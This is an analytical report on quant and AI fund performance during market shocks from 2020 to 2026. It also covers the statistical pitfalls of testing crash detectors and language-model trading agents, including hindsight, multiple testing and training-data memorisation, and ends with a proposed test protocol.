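Coatue, a technology investor, pulled its $350 million quant fund out of the market in early April 2020 because the fund's managers feared that data from the pandemic would mislead their trading program. The program had detected a surge in visits to some retailers' websites, which is usually a good sign for their shares. It did not account for the retailers' closed shops and falling revenues. This was a concept shift that people recognised.

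Coatue's exit came after the market's low on 23 March, too late to avoid the crash. Coatue may also have had other reasons to exit. The fund had gained only about 2% between its launch in May 2019 and February 2020, according to The Next Web, which cites a Business Insider report based on unnamed sources.

### Results of AI funds

Few funds disclose enough to show how much of their trading depends on learned models. Renaissance said in its letter that its funds "depend on models that are trained on historical data". The Next Web describes two small funds, Castle Ridge and Volt, as heavily reliant on AI. By contrast, Coatue's quant fund combined data analysis with traditional stock-picking. D.E. Shaw's Composite fund combines computer-driven and human trading, according to cash.ch (2026), so D.E. Shaw's 2020 gain is weak evidence about learned models.

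The data provider Eurekahedge has an index of 23 AI funds. The table shows the index's results, as reported in Wealth Professional's *Market turmoil forces AI funds to adjust*. The last column combines the two months.

| | February 2020 | March 2020 | Both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI funds | −2.62% | +2.11% | −0.6% |
| All hedge funds | −1.87% | −6.11% | −7.9% |
| S&P 500 | −8.41% | −12.51% | −19.9% |

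The Wall Street Journal suggested that the AI funds' models had adapted by taking in new data and relying less on old data. The figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. Some of the funds had double-digit gains and others had losses about as large. In an equally weighted index of 23 funds, two funds that each gained 25% would add 2.2 percentage points, more than the index's whole gain in March. Eurekahedge also defines AI funds loosely, counting both funds that use neural networks and ordinary quant funds with a little AI. Monthly returns don't show whether the gains came during the crash or in the rebound after 23 March.

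Volt had gained 24% by early June 2020. Its chief strategist credited the fund's practice of reducing its exposure to positions, models and sectors that go against it. The fund can apply this rule using only a record of its losses, without recognising a regime. The rule worked well in a crash that lasted several weeks, but Volt managed only about $30 million, and The Next Web picked it as a success story.

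About 35% of banks in a Bank of England survey reported that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models, according to Alpha Events' *Retraining ML models post-pandemic*. The figure does not separate trading models from others, such as those that assess borrowers. It also counts only banks that noticed a problem, which depends on how closely they monitored their models. Alpha Events also cites a finding by the data provider Refinitiv that the pandemic hurt 72% of investors, and that 12% declared their models obsolete.

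### Why market-neutral funds lost money

A market-neutral fund holds equal amounts of shares long and short, so a general fall in prices should cost it little. Many such funds still lost money in March 2020. Kakushadze's explanation starts with how they earn money in normal times.

Pension funds and other long-term investors often judge companies by the same measures, such as profits relative to the share price, so shares in the same industry tend to move together. These investors trade in large amounts and don't worry about a few cents per share, so their orders push the prices of similar shares slightly apart. Quant funds bet that these gaps will close, but in March 2020 heavy selling of index funds and futures widened them.

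Trading conditions made the losses worse. In normal markets, this strategy works much like market-making. The fund offers to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it, and earns the difference. When prices plunge, its buy orders fill immediately, just before the shares fall further, but few of its sell orders fill. Suppose the fund expects to earn $0.10 a share by shorting at $100.05. If it can find a buyer only at $99.50, it receives $0.55 less per share, more than five times the expected profit. The fund must also borrow shares to short them, and some become expensive or impossible to borrow.

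Kakushadze compares the strategy to selling insurance against a crash, because it earns small, steady profits in most months and occasionally takes a large loss. On this view, the losses of 2020 were part of the strategy's design, and no machine-learning model could have prevented them, because none could have predicted the pandemic from past data.

That argument is convincing about predicting a crash but weaker about recognising one. A monitor can be useful without foreseeing a crash, and simple alarms went off in late February 2020, before most of the fall. Kakushadze also notes that this strategy had lost money in earlier periods of high volatility, as experienced traders knew. These funds therefore faced a familiar danger, even if its cause was new. Cutting positions would still have been expensive once buyers had withdrawn.

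Market-neutral quant funds were down only 3.1% on average by the end of October 2020, although Kakushadze had written in early April that such strategies had been "obliterated". Some funds may have recovered by October, and the average may exclude funds that closed. Kakushadze also notes that some quant strategies made money, for example by shorting oil companies while the oil price more than halved. A fund could have held that position through skill or luck.

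AQR's market-neutral fund shows how a quant fund can lose money without a market crash. On 9 November 2020, good results from Pfizer's vaccine trial led investors to sell recent winners and buy cheap, neglected shares. According to Bloomberg, AQR held many cheap shares in some of its portfolios, but it lost more on its bets on recent winners than it gained from the cheap shares. A week later, the fund was down 19% for the year.

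### Chinese quant funds in February 2024

Many Chinese quant funds track a share index and try to beat it by using a model to choose shares. In the two weeks to 8 February 2024, large funds that tracked the CSI 500, an index of mid-sized companies, trailed it by an average of 12 percentage points, according to Bloomberg's *Quant Models Went Haywire As Chinese Stocks Crashed And Rallied*.

Many of the funds had added shares in companies smaller than those in their index, because small companies had done better for some time. When those shares fell, investors withdrew money and the funds sold. The fall also triggered losses on "snowballs", products that pay interest unless an index drops below a set level, and brokers dumped index futures. Their selling made hedging more expensive for market-neutral funds, some of which had borrowed heavily. These funds also closed positions, which pushed small-company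 shares down further.

Government-led funds then bought funds that tracked particular indices, and the CSI 500 rose almost 13% in the week to 8 February. Only 11% of mainland shares did better, so a fund with 2,000 shares, like those run by the large quant manager High-Flyer, was almost certain to fall behind the index. Regulators also restricted the lending of shares for short selling, which raised the prices of some shares that funds had shorted, and they limited sales by some leveraged funds.

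A model trained on past prices had no data on how the market would behave under these new rules. Mingxi Capital, one of the fund managers, wrote that its models "switched from doing it right to getting it wrong repeatedly". The firm recognised the problem from bad results, and nothing in its account suggests that the models' confidence had fallen beforehand.

Managers disagreed about what to do next. Qilin and Lingjun told investors that they had upgraded their models over the New Year holiday, while Yanfu left its models alone and expected them to recover. Yanfu reported that some of its funds had recovered part of their losses on 8 February. Leaving a model alone may have been the better choice if the losses came from temporary selling, but one day's rebound at one firm is too little evidence to tell.

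### Tariffs in 2025 and the AI sell-off of July 2026

Averages for all hedge funds show only roughly how trading funds fared in the tariff shock of April 2025, a year before the shock in Sanderink's live test. *Les fonds spéculatifs enregistrent leur pire semaine depuis avril 2025*, by Zhen and Sen, reports JPMorgan's estimate that hedge funds lost over 3% in the week to 20 November 2026, their worst week since April 2025. This implies that they had at least one week of similar or larger losses during the tariff shock. Goldman Sachs found that funds' net exposure to shares was about as low in November 2026 as in April 2025, so they had cut risk in both episodes. The figures do not separate quant funds from the rest or show whether the cuts came before the losses.

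In the summer of 2026, investors began to doubt the high prices of AI-related shares. Quant share funds were up 14.4% for the year on 22 June but only 10.8% by 8 July, according to Goldman Sachs figures in CNA (2026). Most of the losses came from shares they had sold short. South Korea had already had six market-wide trading halts that year, half of the total since it introduced them in 2000 (鲍, *动量崩塌、韩股巨震，量化基金面临2025年8月以来最惨回撤！*). A model trained on earlier Korean data would have had few examples of such a market.

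In the week to 17 July, High-Flyer's fund tracking the CSI 1000, an index of small Chinese companies, lost 15.7%, and a similar fund at HanTak lost an estimated 16.1% (The Business Times, *DeepSeek founder's fund slumps 16% as AI rout hits China quants*, 2026). The index fell more than 12%, which accounts for at least three-quarters of High-Flyer's loss. The remainder, at most 3.7 percentage points, came from the choice of shares. The fund had previously beaten the index by an average of 24 percentage points a year, so this shortfall erased up to eight weeks of its usual lead.

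High-Flyer's founder also founded the AI developer DeepSeek, so the fund plausibly uses learned models extensively. This does not show how much those models contributed to that week's loss.

HanTak blamed a change in how its factors moved. A factor is a trait shared by many shares, such as recent price gains or how easily they trade. Bets on several factors had usually offset one another, but in July they lost money together. Suppose a fund makes three equal bets, each with a weekly volatility of 1%. If the bets are unrelated, their combined volatility is 1.7%. If they move together, it is 3%. If each bet also becomes 50% more volatile, in line with the rise in market volatility that HanTak reported, it is 4.5%. A model that still used the old relationships and volatility would estimate little more than a third of the true risk.

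News Anyway (2026), a secondary news site, reports that three other quant funds gained in July. Renaissance's institutional share fund rose 9.2%, after losing about 4% in the first half of the year. Graham's trend-following fund rose 1.8% and Two Sigma's Absolute Return Enhanced fund 0.6%, while Qube's Torus fund lost 0.7%. A fund can gain over a month despite a bad week, so these funds may still have lost money at the same time as High-Flyer.

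The month's most dramatic loss was at Situational Awareness, a fund with large, concentrated bets on AI. It lost 67%, and its borrowing had reportedly reached 400%. If this means its holdings were worth four times its own money, a fall of about 17% in their value would have caused the loss.

### October and November 2026

AI-related shares fell again in October. Renaissance's two institutional funds gained 6% and 4.6%, while many other quant funds lost about 1%, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. Renaissance, which trades on learned models, did much better than in 2020. It had promised investors that year that fixing its funds was its highest priority, so better models may have helped. The October shock was also much milder than the 2020 one for US shares as a whole, with the S&P 500 losing only 0.87%.

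Market-neutral funds lost an average of 2.48% in their worst October on record, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. The article attributes the losses to the unwinding of popular AI positions and a fall in shares that had been rising. The gap between the best and worst managers was 3.66 percentage points.

Chinese quant funds did much worse. Caixin's *全球六成对冲基金10月亏损 中国私募股票策略跌超一成* (2026) puts the average loss for long-only quant funds at 13.93%. The CSI 300, the main index of large Chinese companies, fell 8.5%, so much of this loss again came from the market, but poor stock selection by their models also contributed. Funds in all six long-only groups fell behind their indices, and market-neutral funds lost 3% to 5%, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国量化基金在10月科技股抛售潮中转亏*. The long-only funds were still ahead of their indices for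 the year.

Some funds reduced their positions before the US midterm elections in November 2026. According to a Goldman Sachs note quoted in CNA's *Tech selloff wipes out hedge fund gains, prompting risk cuts and layoffs* (2026), they bought back into the rally on 4 November, the day before shares plunged. Buying back in cancelled much of the benefit of having reduced their positions.

Funds with fixed rules had similar trouble. Funds that adjust their positions to volatility had sold about $400 billion of shares since mid-October, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*. The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 was moving 3% to 6% on some days, too sharply for many trend followers to keep up. These funds had cut risk by late November, but high volatility kept them from buying back when shares recovered.

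Quantedge, a quant fund, gained 7.2% in October and lost 9.4% in November, according to Hedgeweek's *Point72, Millennium and Citadel post gains amid November market selloff*. It was still up 45% for the year. The reversal suggests that one month's gain is weak evidence that a fund's models have recognised new conditions.

### Competing explanations for the losses

Managers often blame their losses on an unprecedented market, and some evidence supports them. Renaissance's hedging errors in 2020 and the effect of new Chinese trading rules in 2024 both suggest a failure to adapt to unfamiliar conditions. But managers also have a reason to prefer this explanation, since it makes a loss look unavoidable. After the February 2024 losses, Yanfu called the chance of a similar loss "very small". Chinese quant funds had severe losses again in July and October 2026.

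Crowding, where many funds hold the same positions, explains the Chinese losses of 2024 at least as well. It also fits the autumn of 2026. At a Morgan Stanley conference on 5 November, an investor warned that AI hardware shares had made up about 40% of the net exposure of the bank's hedge fund clients that summer, according to Hindustan Times' *The Month That Rocked the AI Trade and Rewired Wall Street*. Losses caused by crowding should partly reverse once the selling stops, whereas there is no reason to expect a rebound if a model's signals have stopped working. The quick recovery that Yanfu reported is therefore weak evidence for crowding.

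Borrowing makes a loss larger and can force a fund to sell, but it does not explain why the positions first lost money. In July 2026, borrowing probably turned a bad month into a near-collapse for Situational Awareness. It cannot explain why a CSI 1000 tracking fund fell behind its index unless that fund had also borrowed.

Ordinary factor losses probably explain more than managers suggest in their letters. Suppose a fund has half its money in a bet on recent winners, and that bet loses 10%. The fund should lose 5% even if its model works as intended. If it loses 6%, only the last percentage point needs another explanation. An outsider would need the fund's factor exposures to make this calculation, and managers rarely publish them. AQR's loss in November 2020 and the quant losses of early July 2026 both coincided with sharp reversals in recent winners, so factor losses are a good first guess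 at the cause.

### What returns leave out

A fund's return depends on both its model's forecasts and how much it invested, so the same return can come from very different levels of model confidence. Suppose two funds each lose 5%. One had full positions that fell 5%. The other had halved its positions because its model's uncertainty was high, and those positions fell 10%. The second model's high uncertainty was warranted, but its share selections were worse. To tell the two cases apart, an investor would need each fund's daily confidence scores and positions, recorded before the losses. None of the managers' statements from these shocks includes such a record.

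Averages across funds also depend on which funds report. Citco estimated that hedge funds overall lost 1.2% in October 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds lose 1.2% in October as macro strategies slump, Citco finds*. HFR estimated a loss of 1.36%, according to Caixin, and JPMorgan estimated 3%, according to CNA. Even figures for a single fund can conflict. cash.ch reports that Arini, a credit fund, lost more than 12% in October, while Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds* reports that Arini's main fund lost 19.7%.

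Hedge funds usually report to databases voluntarily, and those that do badly may stop. Suppose 90 funds report an average loss of 1%, while ten others lose 20% each and close without reporting their final month. The published average is −1%, but the true average is −2.9%. An index of 23 AI funds is especially sensitive to missing reports.

The bias can also run the other way, because a successful fund that is closed to outside investors has little reason to publish its returns. Renaissance's most famous fund, Medallion, earned 39% a year after fees from 1988 to 2018, according to The Next Web, but it is not among the three Renaissance funds in Bloomberg's figures for 2020. The public results of the firm's other funds therefore don't show how its best-known learned models performed during the pandemic.

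## What tests on past crashes can show

Funds rarely publish their models' daily confidence scores, so most evidence that a detector can recognise a new market regime comes from backtests. Researchers who ran these tests after 2020 already knew when the March 2020 crash began, how deep it went and when it ended, so a detector that flags the crash in a backtest might not have flagged it live, and it might miss the next shock.

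### Choosing a detector after the event

Hindsight can influence even the choice of an alarm threshold. The VIX closed at 25 on 24 February 2020 and at 39 on 27 February. A developer who knows this can lower the threshold from 30 to 24 and catch the crash three trading days sooner. In January 2020 nobody had that reason to prefer 24, and in other years the lower threshold causes more false alarms. Smoothed regime labels also introduce hindsight because they use later returns. An older formula such as the turbulence index offers some protection, because its inventors could not have fitted it to 2020, but anyone who applies it today still chooses the assets, the reference period and the threshold.

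Trying many detectors makes the problem worse. Suppose a detector's alarm is on 30% of the time, for reasons that have nothing to do with crises. The chance that it covers four given crises by luck is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, so a detector with that record looks impressive. But if the developer tried 100 independent variants and kept the best, the chance that at least one covers all four is

1 − (1 − 0.0081)¹⁰⁰ = 56%

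The variant that covered the first four crises still has only a 30% chance of covering the fifth. Real variants overlap, since two thresholds on the same index are mostly crossed on the same days. If the 100 variants are equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one covers all four earlier crises is 15%.

The developer can also choose which crises count. A single useless detector has a 7% chance of covering at least four out of six crises. Dropping the two misses as "untypical" therefore makes a perfect record by luck almost nine times as likely as it would be on four crises chosen in advance. The definition of a catch matters even more. If a catch means that the alarm is on at least once in the first five days of a crisis, an alarm that is on at random on 30% of days has an 83% chance of catching each crisis.

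*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of trading systems that use large language models. None fully documented how its researchers chose the final version, and the reviewers found no correction for the number of versions tried. One system, FinMem, used the risk setting that earned the most during the test period itself.

Xu and colleagues also explain how to count versions. Four prompts and three memory settings make 12 versions, and running each five times gives 60 results. A developer who keeps the best single run, rather than the version with the best average, is choosing from 60 candidates instead of 12. In the example with four crises, this raises the chance of getting a perfect record by luck from 9% to 39%, assuming the results are independent.

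A developer who has kept a full record of the strategies tried can correct for their number with the deflated Sharpe ratio. It compares the winner with the best result that the same number of useless strategies would typically produce. Over five years, the best of 100 independent useless strategies has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 on average, so a winner with 1.2 is unremarkable. The correction makes the test fairer, but the test still covers only the crises already in the data.

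### Thousands of days, a handful of crises

Ten years of daily data contain about 2,520 trading days but perhaps only four market crises. Each crisis counts as one test of a detector, however many days it lasts, because an alarm that starts on 24 February 2020 will often still be on in mid-March. If a detector catches all four crises, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 40% to 100%. If it catches three, the interval runs from 19% to 99%. Calm days help to measure the false alarm rate but not the detection rate.

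Testing on more markets adds less evidence when those markets fall in the same crises. Li and colleagues ran 17 tests of their trading agents, but these covered only four recessions. If the tests were independent, a detector that signals a crisis at random 30% of the time would have about a 1 in 800 million chance of being right in all 17. If all the indices fall together, the 17 tests amount to only four, and the chance rises to 0.8%. Rerunning a model with new random seeds doesn't add any crises either.

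Pre-registration means publishing the detector, its threshold and the definition of a catch before the test period begins. The developer then tests only one variant, so the 0.8% needs no correction. The drawback is that the test can take years. An alarm that is on 30% of the time has a 2.7% chance of catching three crises out of three by luck, but if a crisis occurs every three years, observing three takes nine years.

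Testing on an untouched holdout is quicker. The developer chooses among the 100 variants using some crises and runs the winner once on others. A useless winner covers two untouched crises 9% of the time, whereas a detector that catches 90% of crises covers both 81% of the time. If the developer adjusts the detector after a bad result and reruns it, the holdout has become part of the development data. A researcher who lived through the 2020 crash also can't treat that crash as fully untouched, because knowledge of it may have influenced the design.

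Catching a crash is stronger evidence that a detector works if its alarm is rarely on. A detector that is on 5% of the time has a 5% chance of catching a given crash by luck. One catch by that detector is about as convincing as two or three by a detector that is on 30% of the time.

### Models trained on the crash

A language model trained on text from after 2020 has probably processed many accounts of the March 2020 crash, including the date of the market low and the central banks' response. Even if a developer tests it using only the news and prices from each day, the model may still use what it learned about the following weeks, so the crash is not an unknown event for it. Systems that search for documents can also retrieve later information, because publishers may revise an article and keep its original date, as *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026)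 points out.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much models remember by asking GPT-4o and two other leading models of the time 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023. Average accuracy ranged from 85% for share prices to 93% for the effects of events.

Time-series foundation models have the same problem if their training data include prices from 2020. A trading strategy may look better than it is because the model has partly memorised what prices did next, while a novelty detector may look worse than it is because the crash was in its training data. For example, an autoencoder trained on data that include 16 March 2020 might reconstruct that day well and raise no alarm, although the same network trained only on data up to 2019 would have raised one.

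Zhang describes the performance of a model with access to future data as a rough upper limit on what a strategy could earn. A pretrained model's backtest on 2020 lies somewhere between that limit and the result it would get without future data, and an outsider who does not know the training data cannot tell where.

### Before and after the training cut-off

Li, Zeng and colleagues tested five trading agents based on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023 (its training cut-off). They compared the agents' results in the middle of 2021 and the second half of 2024, two periods in which the market gained almost the same amount (13.8% and 13.4%). In the second period, which came after the cut-off, the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower.

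In *Look-Ahead-Bench*, Benhenda (2026) ran a similar test on five large US technology shares and included simple trading rules that have no memory of past events. The point-in-time model comes from a vendor that sells models with an effective cut-off of January 2020. The table shows returns, in percentage points, relative to buying and holding the five shares.

| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
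|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Largest point-in-time model | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Moving-average rule | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |
| Random positions | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The three standard language models lost more of their advantage than any of the simple rules did. But even random positions did 10 points worse in the second period, so the two markets differed in ways that are not visible in their similar overall gains. For this reason, Xu and colleagues warn that a decline after the cut-off cannot by itself prove memorisation. The point-in-time model's stable result makes memorisation more likely, although it comes from one vendor's models and five shares.

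In another experiment, Li, Zeng and colleagues changed the agents' inputs, for example by removing important news or replacing prices with a random path. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to the agents having memorised outcomes, but an agent that always recommends buying would get a similar score.

Developers can also try to suppress the memory. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) uses a prompt to draw out what a model remembers, then subtracts the influence of that memory from the model's answer to the actual question. Across 11 models, the correlation between their rankings in 2010–2020 and in 2025 rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The gain is modest, and rankings do not measure how much memory is left.

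In both experiments, the market rose before and after the cut-off, so neither comparison includes a crash. The comparisons show that memory probably inflates profits, but they don't show how much it would improve an agent's results in a test on March 2020.

### Hiding names and dates

Masking replaces company names and dates with neutral labels so that a model can't recall the outcome. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested masking on large Chinese companies. Given only price data and real stock codes, one model described a share as a "defensive blue-chip" and recommended buying more. With the codes hidden, it declined to trade in all 25 cases.

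Masking had little effect on returns when the same model could use research tools. Its median return was −2.11% with real names and dates and −1.83% without them. Masking changed the model's explanations more, shifting their focus from company reputations to recent returns and volatility.

To check the masking, the researchers asked ten models to identify the hidden shares and dates. The best model got both approximately right in only 1.5% of cases. Masking may work less well for a famous crash, because a series with falls of 7.6%, 9.5% and 12% within six trading days resembles March 2020 even when the share names and dates are hidden. The worst of the study's ten short test periods had a fall of only 6.5%.

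Zhu and colleagues also ran ten masked models from January 2024 to April 2026. Five gained more than the Chinese CSI 300 index, which rose 36.9%. Once the effects of the market and of common traits such as momentum were removed, only one model's choice of shares added to its return, by 0.2 percentage points. A backtest that reports only total return can therefore make gains from a rising market look like skill.

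### Language-model traders in falling markets

Tests on events after a model's training cut-off avoid the memory problem, but few of them include a large fall. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) let 13 language models trade 20 large US shares from 3 March to 30 June 2025, a period that includes the April tariff shock. Each model's worst drawdown was between 11.2% and 14.9%, compared with 15.2% for buying and holding the same shares.

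The smaller drawdowns do not show that the models recognised the shock. A portfolio with a constant 10% in cash would have had a drawdown of about 13.7%, and one with 26% in cash would have matched the best model's drawdown. Each model also started with only cash, while the comparison portfolio was fully invested from the first day.

In a separate, less favourable comparison, all the models did worse than buying and holding in the downturn from January to April 2025 and better in the recovery from May to August. The simulation had no trading costs, which favours models that trade every day. Xu and colleagues also note that conflicting dates for the downturn and recovery tests leave it unclear whether some models had already seen part of the data.

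*MEME* (2026), which uses a language model to help forecast share returns, reports low drawdowns in the Chinese market stress of early 2024 and the tariff shock of April 2025. Its extra test for leakage covers only the last quarter of 2025, so good results there make leakage less likely in general but can't rule it out for the two shocks.

In a live test, a model can't remember the outcome because it hasn't happened yet. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) followed 21 models for 50 days, and *When Agents Trade* (2025) ran a two-month test. In the first, models that scored high in general comparisons did not necessarily trade better. In the second, the design of the trading system affected results more than the choice of language model. Tests this short can cover at most one or two crises.

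### Simulated crashes

A simulation can produce as many shocks as a researcher wants, and no model can have memorised their outcomes. In the simplest version, the researcher invents a single market situation. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gave three language models 108 such situations, with five-minute price moves from −6% to +6%. The models reacted differently to these moves, which matters because a model that sells when prices fall can deepen a crash it did not start.

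In *DSLOB*, Cao, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) simulated a market for one share and generated 365 days of order-book data, which list the prices and quantities at which traders are willing to buy and sell. The market had 50 traders who ordered at random, 100 who traded on an estimate of the share's true value, ten who followed trends, and one market-maker. Half the days had no shock, a quarter had a small one and a quarter had a large one.

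The shock came at a random moment between one and two hours after the market opened. It moved the value that the 100 value traders observed, up or down with equal probability, and brought them to the market more often:

arrival rate = normal rate × (1 + A × e^(−θ × time since the shock))

A was 2 for small shocks and 3 for large ones, so these traders initially arrived three or four times as often as usual. θ controls how quickly the rate returns to normal. The average change in value was 200 for small shocks and 400 for large ones, from a starting level of 100,000. If these figures use the same units, a large shock changed the share's value by only about 0.4% on average, far less than prices moved on a bad day in March 2020.

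Cao and colleagues trained three networks to forecast the share's price from the latest 100 order-book records. The training data came from days without shocks. DeepLOB is designed for order books, AdaRNN for data whose distribution changes, and the Transformer for sequences in general. The table shows their forecast errors, so lower numbers are better.

| Network | No shock | Small shock | Large shock |
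|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLOB | 0.66 | 1.08 | 2.25 |
| Transformer | 0.87 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| AdaRNN | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

DeepLOB was the most accurate network in normal conditions and the least accurate after a shock. Its error rose by nearly two-thirds after small shocks and more than tripled after large ones. AdaRNN's error stayed at about 1, but this may not mean that it forecast well after shocks. If prices were rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is common, a network that always forecast the average would have about the same error.

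The experiment measures forecast errors, not whether a monitor would have detected the shock. The data would suit such a test because the exact time of each shock is known. If a monitor caught 90% of about 180 shocks, the margin of error on that rate would be only 4 percentage points, far smaller than for four real crises. But the researchers assume that the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so the data could only test whether a monitor detects covariate shift, not concept shift.

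A researcher can vary the size, speed, direction and timing of a simulated shock, or replay the same shock with a different detector. But the same mechanism generates all 180 shocks. The simulation doesn't include lockdowns, central banks, or bonds that stop rising when shares fall. A detector could catch every simulated shock and still miss a real one with a different cause.

Simulated crashes can also be smaller than real ones. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) used a language model to suggest how different traders behave. Crashes occurred in 17.6% of 500 runs, within the 5% to 40% range taken from real data, but the simulation did not reproduce the full size of the most extreme real crashes. The language model probably learned about traders from accounts of past crashes, which limits how new the simulated behaviour can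 be.

### A test protocol

The following steps draw on recommendations by Xu and colleagues and on *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey that calls for keeping past and future data strictly separate.

1. Before the test, write down the assets, inputs, threshold and trading response. Define a crisis, for example a 15% fall within 30 trading days, and a timely alarm, for example one within five trading days of the peak.
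2. Use only data that were available on the day, including the original versions of figures that were later revised. If the signal needs the closing price, trade on the next day. Test a pretrained model only on events after its training cut-off, or use a version whose training data end before the crisis.
3. Keep a record of every variant, including the failures. Choose one, then run it once on crises that played no part in the choice.
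4. Report the delay for each crisis together with the number of false alarms per year and the share of days on which the alarm was on.
5. Subtract trading costs, including those of false alarms. In a test of the TradingAgents system that Xu and colleagues cite, costs reduced the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22.
6. Run a plain volatility rule on the same days, with its threshold set beforehand so that its alarm is on about as often as the detector's.

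The volatility rule can use the exponentially weighted average with a decay of 0.94. In the rough calculation for 2020, this average passed 1.4% a day by 27 February. A learned detector that first reacted in March would have been slower than this one-line formula.

The table shows how the results might look, with invented numbers and a cost of 0.2% for selling the portfolio and buying it back.

| | Learned detector | Volatility rule |
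|---|---|---|
| Days with the alarm on | 5% | 5% |
| Untouched crises caught in time | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Median delay, in trading days | 4 | 5 |
| False alarms per year | 5 | 3 |
| Yearly cost of false alarms | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Here the learned detector catches one more crisis and is typically a day faster, but its false alarms cost an extra 0.4% a year. One crisis is too little evidence to justify that cost, so an investor would have good reason to keep using the volatility rule and keep recording the detector's alarms without trading on them.
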